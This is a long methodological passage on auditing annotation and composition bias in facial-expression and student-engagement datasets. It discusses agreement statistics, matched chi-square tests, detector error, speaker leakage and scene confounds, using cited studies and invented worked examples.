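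The researchers told labellers to give a 1 to anyone looking around the room or at another person. One labeller rated 120 ten-second clips and, separately, 40 shuffled still images from each. The averaged image ratings correlated at 0.85 with the clip ratings, but a longer glance away does affect the average. In one clip, a student turned to the experimenter, who was speaking to him. The labeller followed the rule for the still images and marked them as not engaged, then rated the whole clip as highly engaged because the student was listening intently. Whitehill and colleagues treat this as the labeller's inconsistency, but it also shows that the written rule differs from what the labeller understands by engagement.

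Agreement depended heavily on what people were rating:

| Material | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| 60-second clips, two labellers | 0.39 |
| 10-second clips, seven labellers | 0.68 |
| Single images, seven labellers | 0.56 |
| Telling level 1 from level 4 | 0.96 |

Long clips were hard to rate because a student could be distracted at the start and absorbed by the end. The agreement figures all compare each labeller with the average of the others, which usually gives higher values than comparing labellers in pairs. The 0.96 agreement covers only the two ends of the scale, whereas levels 3 and 4 made up 84% of the images in the main dataset. When an image's average rating rounded to 4, individual labellers chose 3 more often (55%) than 4 (42%). The instructions let each labeller decide what deserves praise, so personal habits have the most influence in the part of the scale where most images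 fall.

To find out which signs the labellers had used, the researchers trained a simple model to separate level 4 from the other levels, using software estimates of 20 facial movements and the position of the head. Among the five features with the largest weights, sideways tilting of the head counted most strongly against level 4, followed by raised inner brows, closed eyes, and tilting the head up or down. A raised upper lip (AU10) counted in favour, though hands covering the mouth may have confused the software. AU12, the main movement in a smile, was not among the five.

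This is some evidence that people can judge engagement without relying mainly on smiles. But students playing against the clock, mostly alone, probably have little reason to smile. The weights are also only an indirect guide to the labellers' thinking, because when the model was given one image from level 4 and one from another level, it ranked them correctly just about 70% of the time.

Whitehill and colleagues also compared the labels with test scores for 21 students, which few other projects have done. The share of a student's images labeled level 4 had a correlation of 0.47 with the score on a test after the training session (the posttest). The score on a test before the session (the pretest) predicted the posttest about as well, with a correlation of 0.44. But the share of level 4 images had a higher correlation, 0.57, with the pretest. With the pretest score held constant, its correlation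 with the posttest fell to 0.29, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant link with improvement. Students who were already good at the game may simply have looked more engaged. The researchers suspect that high scorers had less room to improve, and a sample of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate link with learning.

### Crowd votes and an expert list

For *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) collected ten votes per clip from a pool of 1,690 online annotators, who rated engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration at four levels each. The annotators received instructions, examples and a test question, but the paper lists no behaviours that should count as engagement. Much of the decision about what counted was therefore left to the annotators.

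Gupta and colleagues checked crowd annotators against psychologists, who worked in teams of three to agree on labels for 1,157 clips. The researchers removed every annotator whose kappa with the psychologists was below 0.5, then combined the remaining votes with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It estimates the most likely label for each clip, uses these labels to estimate each annotator's error rates, and repeats the two steps, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate. But it estimates accuracy from the other votes, so if most annotators mistake smiles for engagement, it will give less weight to the few who don't.

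The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips that the psychologists had labelled. This figure may be too high, because the researchers had used the same clips to decide which annotators to keep. They also showed 100 clips with their labels to ten people without special training, and the majority agreed with 84 of the labels, but people who are shown a label may be inclined to accept it.

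Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CMOSE*, wrote the convention down. Their dataset has 12,193 video segments from online classes in giving presentations, and seven labellers followed a list of behaviours that indicate engagement. The main text credits the list to three experienced teachers, while the supplement describes two psychology experts who scored each behaviour, with higher scores for greater engagement. Some of the scores are:

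| Behaviour | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 9 | 10 |
| Smiling | 7 | 7 |
| Speaking | 6 | 10 |
| Focusing on a point on the screen | 5 | 7 |
| Consistent gaze direction | 5 | 6 |
| Arms crossed | 4 | 7 |
| Looking down | 4 | 4 |
| Blank stare | 3 | 4 |

Both experts scored smiling at least as high as looking steadily at the screen, so labellers who follow the list will tend to rate a smiling participant above an equally attentive one with a still face. That may suit a class where people talk to a coach and to one another, but it would suit a recorded lecture much less well. The experts also differed by two points or more on 10 of the 25 behaviours they both scored, so another pair might have produced a noticeably different list.

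The list's advantage is that an outsider can read it and object to the score for smiling. To find out whether DAiSEE's annotators gave smiles similar weight, one would have to analyze their labels.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Wu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.84 and conclude that their labellers agreed closely. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the clips:

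ICC = V(clips) / [V(clips) + V(labellers) + V(rest)].

V(labellers) is the variation due to some people giving higher ratings than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as lapses of attention. An ICC of 0.84 means that the labels are reliable, in that labellers applied much the same standard. The formula has no term for validity, which is the degree to which the labels capture the construct.

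Suppose attention accounts for 0.44 of the total variation in ratings, and the annotators' shared habit of rating smiling people higher accounts for another 0.40. Attention and smiling both differ between clips, so both parts belong to V(clips), and the ICC is 0.84. If smiling is unrelated to attention, the correlation between a single rating and attention is √0.44, or about 0.66. If attention accounted for the whole 0.84, the ICC would be the same, but the correlation would be about 0.92. In a more extreme case, the invented annotators who follow the "or" rule exactly agree perfectly but are still wrong about a quarter of the people.

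Reliability still matters because it limits how well a rating can measure the construct. With an ICC of 0.30, a single rating could not correlate with the construct above √0.30, or about 0.55, however sensible the instructions were. A low ICC therefore shows that something is wrong, even though a high one does not establish validity.

Wu and colleagues also support their labels by testing whether training on them helps with another engagement dataset, EngageWild. A model trained first on CMOSE and then on EngageWild reached 52% accuracy on EngageWild, compared with 46% for a model trained on EngageWild alone. Starting from DAiSEE instead lowered accuracy to 35%, so having more clips does not by itself explain the gain. But EngageWild has only 197 clips, and its labellers also matched facial expressions to levels of engagement. A labelling convention shared by the two datasets would improve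 transfer just as a valid measure of engagement would.

Some reported agreement figures compare a model with human labels rather than annotators with one another. Lin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for emotional engagement between their model and the human labels. Because those labels depend only on gaze, the kappa mainly shows that the model learned to detect gaze. Lin and colleagues used this agreement to justify letting the model label further clips, which extends the gaze rule to the rest of the dataset.

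### Thirty datasets and many definitions

*Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) reviewed 30 datasets from online and computer-based learning. Very few used a scale that psychologists had validated. Many treated engagement as a single quality without saying what it consisted of. Others labelled only feelings, only behaviour or, in one case, only whether the student's mind was wandering. Some scales were continuous and others had two to six levels, and one label could cover anything from a single image to half an hour. One project gave its observers no guidance on what engagement meant.

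Several definitions of engagement make emotion part of the label. One research group divided the valence-arousal plane into regions and assigned each region a level of engagement. Another converted basic facial expressions directly into an engagement score between 0 and 1. In one dataset, students who were on task but showed no emotional engagement could not receive the top level. A team that wants to measure attention or interest would have to change these definitions, because more careful annotation would not remove emotion from the label.

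Khan and colleagues describe two protocols that label feelings and behaviour separately, at least at first. In BROMP, trained observers watch each student in the classroom for up to 20 seconds. They record whether the student is on task separately from states such as boredom or delight, and must reach a kappa above 0.6 to take part. HELP uses recordings of the student and the screen. It also labels the two separately, but then combines them into "engaged" or "not engaged". If the original labels are kept, later users can combine them differently, and auditors can check whether a satisfied expression changes the engagement label given to a student who is on task.

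The reviewers recommend collecting both observers' ratings and self-reports. This would make a built-in cue easier to notice, because a rule about smiles affects observers' labels much more directly than it affects self-reports.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Even with careful instructions, annotators may let their judgement on one scale influence their rating on another, which is called a halo effect. If interest and pleasantness are unrelated and vary equally, but annotators add half of their pleasantness rating to their interest rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of about 0.45. Direct evidence of halo effects in engagement labels is thin. Gupta and colleagues noticed that clips with low engagement generally had high boredom, which could be a halo effect or could simply be true of bored people. A team can test this by giving the two scales to different annotators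 and checking whether the correlation weakens.

Forced choices can also introduce a cue. Gupta and colleagues left out a neutral option because crowd annotators in early trials often chose it when they were unsure. This produced more decisive labels, but an unsure annotator still has to choose somehow, and a smile is easy to see. If the annotators of the invented dataset cannot read 30% of the clips in each group and label those by whether the person is smiling, but label all the others correctly, the labels will have a correlation of 0.30 with smiling. A "cannot tell" option, which some of the datasets reviewed by Khan and colleagues had, avoids this. Unlike a neutral rating, it does not record the person as moderately engaged.

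Annotators may also have information that the model doesn't receive. For the master's thesis *Aff-Wild Database and AffWildNet*, Liu (2019) rated valence and arousal in YouTube videos after watching each one in full and studying the subtitles. Tears at an award ceremony counted as positive and a sarcastic smile as negative. These labels are probably more accurate than a stranger's guess from the face alone, but the model received only cropped images of faces. If a sarcastic smile looks the same as a sincere one and 90 out of 100 such smiles are sincere, the best prediction from the face is that all 100 are positive, which is wrong for the 10 sarcastic smiles however carefully they were labeled. A team can measure the problem by having a second group label some of the clips from only the input the model receives, then comparing the two sets of labels.

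### A checklist for the instructions

The same checks apply to the prompt if a vision-language model assigns the labels.

- Write the target at the top of the instructions, and question every line that describes something else, such as enjoyment.
- List each visible sign with the label it leads to, and describe an interested person who would not show it.
- Calculate the label for every combination of scores, and note which signs can change it.
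- Decide what annotators should do when the signs conflict, for instance when someone takes notes with a blank face.
- Look for warnings, missing categories and forced choices in the annotation software.
- Compare what the annotators can see and hear with what the model will receive.
- Ask several annotators to explain their labels for a few conflict clips, and write down any rule they mention that is not in the instructions.
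- Report agreement between annotators as evidence of consistency, and compare a sample of labels with self-reports or behaviour to test validity.

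## Testing whether annotators label the same behaviour differently

Written instructions are only part of an annotation convention, since annotators also have habits that they never mention. A statistical test can find such habits in the finished labels. It compares people who behave alike but differ in the suspected cue:

1. Choose a measure of the relevant behaviour that does not come from the label itself, such as action units for an emotion label or gaze for an interest label.
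2. Group the clips so that everyone in a group has about the same value on this measure.
3. Within each group, calculate how often annotators gave the label to people with the cue and to people without it.
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference, and report how large it is.

In the invented dataset, matching on the attention cue produces two groups of 500 clips. Among attentive people, annotators labelled 240 of the 250 smilers "interested" but only 140 of the 250 non-smilers, a gap of 40 points. If smiling made no difference, one would expect about 190 in each. A chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four combinations of smile and label:

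50²/190 + 50²/190 + 50²/60 + 50²/60 ≈ 110.

When a cue and a label are unrelated, this sum exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Among inattentive people, the gap is 56 points and the sum is about 170, so the annotators fail the test in both groups.

A chi-square test assumes that clips are independent, which is rarely true for video. DAiSEE has about 81 clips per person, so one cheerful student whom annotators happen to find engaging can affect dozens of labels. A team can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of people rather than clips and checking how much the gap varies.

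### Why the clips have to match

Chen and Joo demonstrated the test in 2021, with happiness as the label and gender as the suspected cue. In symbols, their condition that men and women with the same action units have the same chance of the label is

Y ⟂ Z | AU,

where Y is the label, Z is gender and AU stands for the action units that define the expression.

Matching separates annotation bias from composition bias because it removes differences in how often each group smiles. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset smile, and annotators label 90% of smilers and 10% of non-smilers "happy", whatever their gender. Then 58% of the women and 42% of the men are labelled "happy". This gap comes entirely from the choice of photographs, and it disappears when one compares smiling women with smiling men.

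A difference in how often men and women smile can also hide annotation bias. Suppose instead that 40% of the women and 50% of the men smile. Annotators label 95% of smiling women and 20% of unsmiling women "happy", but only 90% of smiling men and 10% of unsmiling men. Exactly half of each gender then has the label, even though annotators are more likely to give it to women than to men with the same expression.

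Many audits don't match faces by behaviour before comparing their labels. Dominguez-Catena (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, examined FER+, a dataset with almost equal numbers of men and women. Men made up only 38.7% of the faces labelled "happy", and women only 36.3% of those labelled "angry". These percentages could arise because the women in the photographs smiled more or because annotators judged the same smile differently.

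This difference in method may explain an apparent conflict about race. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) measured bias in four datasets, including AffectNet, and found that race was the most prominent source. Its statistics don't hold action units fixed. Chen and Joo matched faces on action units and found no consistent racial pattern in the happiness labels. Both results can be correct, because a dataset can represent racial groups very unevenly while its annotators label the same expression the same way across groups.

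### What Chen and Joo found

Chen and Joo tested two laboratory datasets and three from the web. The laboratory datasets were the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), with 980 photographs of 70 people, and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), with 1,207 photographs. The web datasets were ExpW (91,793 faces), RAF-DB (15,339 faces) and random samples from AffectNet. The researchers used the program OpenFace to estimate AU6 and AU12 for each face. Where a dataset did not record gender, they inferred it with a classifier that was 94.5% accurate on test faces.

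The table gives the share of men and women labelled "happy" among faces with raised lip corners (AU12), with or without raised cheeks (AU6). KDEF had too few faces with AU12 alone.

| Dataset | Action units | Men | Women | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, manual labels | AU12 only | 60.8% | 72.5% | Yes |
| AffectNet, manual labels | AU6 and AU12 | 77.8% | 86.0% | Yes |
| ExpW | AU12 only | 66.3% | 77.0% | Yes |
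| ExpW | AU6 and AU12 | 80.1% | 87.0% | Yes |
| RAF-DB | AU12 only | 82.2% | 86.8% | Yes |
| RAF-DB | AU6 and AU12 | 80.8% | 90.5% | Yes |
| CFD | AU12 only | 38.3% | 48.7% | No |
| CFD | AU6 and AU12 | 88.4% | 89.0% | No |
| KDEF | AU6 and AU12 | 83.8% | 77.1% | No |

In the web collections, annotators labelled women "happy" more often than men with the same action units. The difference was smaller or absent among faces without AU12. The gap appeared in RAF-DB even though about 40 people had labelled each image. RAF-DB also came with its own gender labels, so errors by the gender classifier can't explain the result there.

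The laboratory collections showed no significant gap, but this is limited evidence that their labels are fair. For faces with AU12 only, the gap in CFD was 10.4 points, close to the 10.7 points in ExpW. Judging from the reported p-value, CFD probably had fewer than 200 such photographs, whereas detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 350 men and 350 women. Faces with both action units provide better evidence of fair labels, since the gap was under one point in CFD and favoured men in KDEF. Chen and Joo attribute the difference between laboratory and web collections to expert vetting. Another possible reason is that posed photographs can be labelled with the expression the photographer requested, which leaves annotators little to judge.

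AffectNet also contains images labelled by a neural network trained on the manual labels. Among faces with AU12 only, the network labelled 81.1% of men and 87.3% of women "happy". Among faces with neither action unit, the gap between men and women was 8.5 points in the network's labels and 3.9 in the manual labels. Chen and Joo confirmed the effect on classifiers by adjusting the ExpW labels, which almost removed the gap from a model's outputs. They also propose a training method that uses action units.

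Younger people were also more likely than older people to be labelled "happy". Among manually labelled AffectNet faces with AU12 only, annotators gave that label to 70.5% of people under 40 and 58.4% of the rest. Men were more likely than women to be labelled "angry". Among AffectNet faces with lowered brows (AU4), annotators gave that label to 28.7% of men and 11.2% of women. But anger involves four action units, and the researchers held only one fixed at a time, so the men may have differed from the women in the other three.

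### Errors in the detector

The comparison depends on OpenFace detecting smiles the same way in men and women. If it doesn't, faces that seem to match may show different expressions. Chen and Joo therefore compared its output with experts' codes for 24,600 images from another collection, EmotionNet. Its accuracy for AU12 was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women, and its accuracy for AU6 was 85.9% and 86.0%. They concluded that OpenFace makes mistakes but is unbiased, so any remaining gap must come from the annotators.

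That conclusion is too strong, because equal accuracy does not guarantee equally good matching. Chen and Joo also report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detected smiles that are real) and recall (the share of real smiles that are detected). For AU12, F1 was 0.830 for men and 0.866 for women. If false alarms and misses were equally common, precision would equal F1, so 17% of the men and 13.4% of the women whom OpenFace marked as smiling would not have been smiling.

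If annotators labelled 80% of real smilers and 10% of non-smilers "happy", whatever their gender, the 0.036 difference in precision would produce a gap of about 2.5 points (0.036 × 0.70). The actual gaps for all faces with AU12 were 8.2 points in AffectNet, 7.4 in RAF-DB and 9.1 in ExpW. Detector errors could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, provided OpenFace worked about as well on those datasets as on EmotioNet.

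Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, explain why even random errors can create a false difference. In their example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat left a correlation of 0.33, because days with the same rating still differed in temperature. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the false link was significant in 92% of runs.

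Larger samples make this problem worse because a test can then detect even a small leftover difference. A tiny p-value from 91,793 faces is therefore not enough to attribute the difference to the annotators. The size of the difference is more informative, especially when compared with an estimate of what measurement error alone could produce.

Another concern is that women in web photographs may smile more broadly than men, a difference that is lost when each action unit is reduced to present or absent, as Chen and Joo did. Gender still predicted the label in a regression that controlled for AU6 and AU12, but software measures the strength of a smile imprecisely. In *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, automated AU12 estimates explained at most about 25% of the variation in electrical recordings from the smile muscle.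 The smiles in that experiment were subtle, so the figure may be higher for broad ones.

The anger results are less certain than the happiness results because the check on OpenFace went less well. Its accuracy for AU4 was 85.4% for men and 92.8% for women. Chen and Joo set a separate detection threshold for each gender, which lowered the accuracy for women to 85.5%, almost equal to that for men. This could have made OpenFace detect frowns in more women who weren't frowning, and those women are less likely to be labelled "angry". The EmotioNet experts had not coded two of the other three action units for anger, so nobody could check those.

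A detector that passes a check on one dataset can fail on another. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* found that accuracy varied with the action unit and the context. In *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024), a detector applied to new data without adaptation had the worst gender fairness of the methods compared. A team should therefore have a trained coder check a sample of its own clips, and compare the detector's precision and recall, as well as its accuracy, between people with and without the cue.

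### Evidence that does not need a detector

Experiments can keep the expression fixed. In *When he smiles*, Carrito, Bismarck and colleagues (2023) blended photographs of neutral faces into 24 composites and changed their shapes to make them more feminine or more masculine. Participants rated the feminine versions as happier and the masculine versions as angrier. In *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults*, male and female faces showed the same muscle movements, but evaluators judged happiness as more intense on the female faces. These results make it more likely that annotators contribute to the gap in web datasets.

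They leave the reason open. Observers may expect women to be happier, or the shape of a face may resemble an expression. Either way, the label would be wrong about the expression. Carrito and colleagues describe earlier work in which lowering the brow ridge made faces look both more masculine and angrier. Such a resemblance could also confuse software, which might be why OpenFace had trouble with AU4.

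A later test used text and controlled for the emotion people said they felt. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,001 descriptions of events, each with a known emotion. Five annotators guessed the emotion after the word for it was removed. They got 27.8% of the labels wrong on men's texts and 23.6% on women's. Using the majority label for each text reduced the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but the gap did not shrink.

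Unlike Chen and Joo's test, this one does not hold the visible evidence fixed. Men may have described their feelings less clearly, and then even fair annotators would make more mistakes with their texts. A difference in errors therefore shows that the labels are less accurate for one group, but not that annotators judge the same evidence differently depending on the group.

### From gender to smiles

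To test interest labels, a team replaces gender with smiling and the action units with a measure of attention or interest. It then compares smilers with non-smilers who are equally attentive, or who report equal interest. These two versions can give different results:

| Held fixed | What a higher rate of "interested" labels for smilers suggests |
|---|---|
| Visible attention | Annotators give smiles extra weight when attention looks the same |
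| Self-reported interest | Labels miss interest more often, or assume it less often, in people who don't smile |

If interested smilers also look at the screen more than interested non-smilers, the self-report version will show a gap even when annotators ignore smiles. The attention version won't, if it measures gaze well. Running both helps a team decide whether to change the annotators' rule or look for evidence outside the video.

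People can also hide a lack of interest. In *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, students said they had pretended to participate in 23% of ten-minute intervals. Observers rated an average of 85% of the group as engaged at those times, and their ratings did not correlate with the students' own. Matching on visible behaviour would group the students who were pretending with those who were really involved.

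The attention measure needs to be finer than on-task versus off-task. Nearly all the behaviour that Hu and Gao observed was on-task, so matching on that alone would put active participants and listeners in the same group. Happy expressions were more common during active participation than during listening. If annotators rated active students as more engaged, smilers would receive higher ratings even if the annotators ignored smiles. A fair comparison would also match students on whether they were participating actively or listening.

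Head position is a doubtful substitute for attention. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, recorded 163 people describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Head turning was the only movement more common for interest than for the emotions overall, perhaps because people look away to think. The difference was small, and people watching a screen may behave differently from people telling a story. Still, a measure that counts every turned head as inattention could misclassify interested people as inattentive.

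Measurement error matters even more if smiling and interest are truly related. Suppose 70% of smilers and 30% of non-smilers are interested, and annotators label everyone correctly. A team then matches clips with an attention measure that is right 80% of the time. Among people who appear attentive, 90% of the smilers but only 63% of the non-smilers are interested, so the test shows a gap of 27 points although the annotators made no mistakes. With a measure that is right 95% of the time, the false gap is still about 9 points. (In the invented dataset, smiling and interest are unrelated, so random errors in the attention measure would create no false gap.)

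Some existing datasets could support such a test. *OPEN* (2025), a dataset of older patients in virtual rehabilitation sessions, has separate labels for on-task behaviour, feelings and engagement. An auditor could take the patients labelled "on task", use software to detect smiles, and compare how often annotators labelled smilers and non-smilers "engaged". But if the same annotators assigned all the labels, a smile might also have influenced their judgement of who was on task. The self-report version could use DREAMS, a dataset described in *PriorNet*, in which 32 people rated their own engagement every 40 seconds while watching videos. Outside annotators could label the same recordings without seeing those ratings.

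### An audit that expected engagement to look pleasant

Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Bias*, audited labels by comparing them with valence and arousal instead of attention. They took 100 images each of engagement and boredom from DAiSEE, and 100 each of fear and anger from AffectNet. They used two models, HSEmotion and EmoNet, to estimate the valence and arousal of each face. They compared the estimates with the region where they expected each emotion to fall, based on James Russell's circumplex model, which arranges emotions by valence and arousal.

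They expected engagement to have positive valence and moderate arousal. When many of the faces labelled as engaged had neutral or slightly negative valence, they concluded that the class contained substantial label noise. This conclusion assumes the link between pleasure and engagement that an auditor needs to test. A student who concentrates on a difficult problem with a blank face can be fully engaged, so a neutral valence estimate is not evidence that the label is wrong.

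Acting on the audit could make labels worse. In the invented dataset, annotators labelled 560 people "interested", and 380 of those labels (68%) were correct. Suppose a team treats smiling as positive valence and discards the 160 "interested" labels for people who weren't smiling. This removes 140 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. Of the remaining 400 labels, 240 (60%) are correct, and everyone still labelled "interested" is smiling.

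The measurements are also unreliable. On a scale from −1 to 1, HSEmotion gave the engaged faces an average valence of −0.015, while EmoNet gave them −0.415. With 100 images and the reported spread, sampling error should be only a few hundredths, so the disagreement comes mainly from the models. Averaging two such different estimates does not show which is right. If several of the images show the same people, the averages are also less representative of DAiSEE as a whole.

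The published averages do not clearly support the verdicts either:

| Label | HSEmotion valence | HSEmotion arousal | EmoNet valence | EmoNet arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.015 | 0.270 | −0.415 | 0.375 |
| Boredom | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Fear | −0.249 | 0.452 | −0.023 | 0.041 |
| Anger | −0.249 | 0.452 | −0.044 | 0.066 |

HSEmotion's averages for fear and anger are identical, which is very unlikely for two different sets of images. The text gives its average valence for fear as −0.029 instead of −0.249. The researchers also report the share of each class that falls inside an ellipse drawn around it. For boredom, fear and anger, this share is identical in both models to the last digit. Some of these repetitions are probably copying errors. Vedantham and colleagues say that anger fits its expected region and fear does not, but the averages for the two emotions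 hardly differ.

In both models, bored faces had more positive valence than engaged faces, by about 0.09 in HSEmotion and 0.42 in EmoNet. This is some evidence that DAiSEE's annotators did not rely heavily on smiles to identify engagement, because one would then expect engaged faces to have the more positive valence. The possible copying errors and the gap between the two models' results weaken this evidence, as does the fact that the researchers did not match students on attention. They also excluded ambiguous images and those with more than one emotion, which may have removed engaged students who were smiling for another reason.

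## Checking how the recordings were chosen and split

The earlier example of the comedy evening and the compulsory safety briefing shows how a classifier can learn a spurious cue even from correct labels. Suppose a team records 500 correctly labelled clips at each event. At the comedy evening, 400 clips show an interested person, and at the briefing only 100 do. Whether or not they are interested, 80% of people smile at the comedy evening and 20% at the briefing.

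| Group | Interested | Not interested |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy evening, smiling | 320 | 80 |
| Comedy evening, not smiling | 80 | 20 |
| Safety briefing, smiling | 20 | 80 |
| Safety briefing, not smiling | 80 | 320 |

Over the whole dataset, 340 of the 500 smilers are interested (68%), compared with 160 of the 500 non-smilers (32%). Composition bias links both smiling and the room to interest, so a smile detector would match 68% of the labels and a model that only recognised the room would match 80%.

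### Tables to make before training

An auditor can find such links by counting how often each label occurs with each property of the recordings.

| Compare the label with | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Person | Some people have almost only one label |
| Setting | One room or activity supplies most of the "interested" clips |
| Camera | Labels differ between devices or image qualities |
| Age and gender | A group's share of the clips changes from label to label |
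| Expression | Smilers have the label more often than non-smilers |
| Recording session | Labels depend on the day, or on whether a clip comes early or late |

Cramér's V summarises each table in one number:

V = √[χ² / (n × m)].

Here χ² is the chi-square sum used earlier to test the annotators, n is the number of clips, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the property and the label are unrelated and 1 if they are linked as closely as possible. In the example, V is 0.60 for setting and 0.36 for smiling. When the auditor makes a separate smiling table for each setting, V drops to 0, so setting accounts for the whole link between smiling and the label.

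V can't distinguish composition bias from annotation bias, so the auditor still needs the matched comparison from the previous section.

V is also above zero by chance, especially in tables with many rows. If DAiSEE's engagement labels were unrelated to which of its 112 people was in the clip, V would still be about 0.11. Shuffling the labels and recalculating V many times gives the chance baseline for any table.

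### From a biased dataset to a biased model

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, traced links of this kind from datasets into trained models. They distinguish representational bias, in which a group is over- or under-represented in the whole dataset, from stereotypical bias, in which its share differs between labels. AffectNet's training images contain both. White people make up 68% of the faces, and their share stays between 64% and 73% for every emotion. Women make up 51% of the faces, but 60% of those labelled "happy" and 28% of those labelled "angry". From these counts, V between gender and emotion is about 0.19. (Software estimated everyone's gender and race, so the figures are approximate.)

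The researchers first discarded images until every group was equally common under every label. They then removed more images to create biased versions, all with the same number of images and the same mix of emotions. Some versions had too many or too few people from one group under every label. Others had an imbalance only among happy faces, or opposite imbalances among angry and sad faces. With repeats, this produced 198 datasets. The researchers trained one network on each and tested it on AffectNet's 3,488 test images.

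Stereotypical bias in a dataset, measured by Cramér's V, predicted bias in the model fairly well. Demographic parity, which compares how often a model predicts each emotion for different groups, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with Cramér's V, and the six other measures of model bias had correlations above 0.53. Stereotypical bias also raised the models' error rate, by up to 5% in the datasets with the most extreme gender bias.

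Across all the datasets, representational bias barely correlated with any of the seven measures, but the stronger effect of stereotypical bias may have hidden its influence. In the datasets with only representational bias, that bias had a correlation of 0.83 with one measure of model bias. For a team worried about smiles, a dataset that concentrates smilers under "interested" is therefore a more urgent problem than one that simply contains many smilers.

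A single V can understate the problem. Datasets with imbalances in both anger and sadness had a lower V than those with an imbalance only in happiness, probably because nearly half of all the faces were happy. But the datasets with both imbalances produced more biased models by most measures. An auditor should therefore look at each label in the table as well as at V. The experiments also made many datasets far more imbalanced than AffectNet itself, and a rank correlation describes the order of the models rather than the size of the effect.

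### Recognising the person

If clips of the same person appear in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by exploiting what it has learned about that person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured this effect directly in models that classify emotion in speech. They trained seven models from five published papers on each of three collections of acted speech, once with a random split, so that the test speakers also appeared in training, and once with only new speakers in the test set. All 21 combinations of model and collection did worse with new speakers, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

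| Model | Collection | Shared speakers | New speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech model | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | 96.8% | 89.9% | 6.9 |
| Pretrained speech model | SAVEE (4 speakers) | 84.4% | 58.8% | 25.7 |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS (24 speakers) | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
| EmoFormer | EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% | 30.9 |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE (4 speakers) | 88.1% | 25.0% | 63.1 |

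Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance comes from recognising speakers. Performance does drop on new speakers, but this explanation is too simple, because every actor in the three main collections performed every emotion, so knowing who is speaking does not by itself reveal the emotion. The models more likely learned how each actor sounds when angry or sad, which doesn't help with a new speaker. On SAVEE, they also had only two speakers to learn from, because one of the four was set aside for testing and another for validation.

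Altered copies probably account for another part of the gap. To get more training data, some of the original studies added noise to the recordings or changed their pitch or speed before splitting them, so versions of the same recording could end up on both sides of a random split. Models trained with these copies lost 29 to 63 points on the three main collections, and the others lost 7 to 31. The two groups also differ in other ways, but the losses without copies suggest that sharing speakers across the split matters too.

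A small gap can simply reflect low accuracy to begin with. One model lost only 8.3 points on EMO-DB, but its accuracy with shared speakers was just 61.7%. The pretrained speech model had both high accuracy and a small gap on that collection. It had learned from 960 hours of unlabelled speech before it was trained on any emotion labels, which may have made it less dependent on individual voices.

Identity can be an even easier shortcut in engagement datasets, where some people may have mostly high labels and others mostly low ones. If 70 of a student's 80 clips are labelled "very engaged", a model that recognises the student's glasses or bookshelf can get those 70 right without detecting engagement. DAiSEE's standard split prevents this by using 70 people for training, 22 others for validation and another 20 for testing, according to *Affect-driven Ordinal Engagement Measurement from Video*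 (Abedi and Khan, 2021).

### Backgrounds that predict emotions

Backgrounds can stand in for emotions in the same way. EMOTIC is a collection of photographs of people in everyday surroundings, with 26 labels that include happiness, anger and engagement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, used a scene classifier to identify the kind of place in each photograph and checked whether photographs from that place fell on both sides of an emotion label, such as happy and not happy. For each kind of place c they calculated the entropy

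H(Y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c),

where the sum runs over the two sides. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 if half the photographs from a place are labelled "happy", about 0.47 if 90% are, and 0 if all or none are. About 45% of the kinds of place had zero entropy for happiness, and about 40% had zero entropy for anger. Party scenes, for example, appeared almost entirely among the happy photographs.

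These percentages probably overstate the bias, because when a place has few photographs, most of them can easily share a label by chance. If half of all photographs were happy, a place with three photographs would have zero entropy a quarter of the time. Shuffling the labels would again show how much bias to expect by chance. But the researchers also give an example of the bias affecting a model. Most training photographs with a lot of vegetation had positive labels, and the model wrongly predicted positive emotions for people in similar surroundings whose labels were negative.

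Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the link. Annotators tend to assume that people surrounded by greenery feel good (annotation bias), and photographs of happy people in pleasant places are easier to collect (composition bias). In the longer version of the work, *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024), Yang, Yang and colleagues point out that surroundings can also help when a face is blurred or hidden. People at parties probably are happier than average, so recognising a party may help a classifier that will be used only on similar photographs, but the same classifier would do poorly on someone who is miserable at a party.

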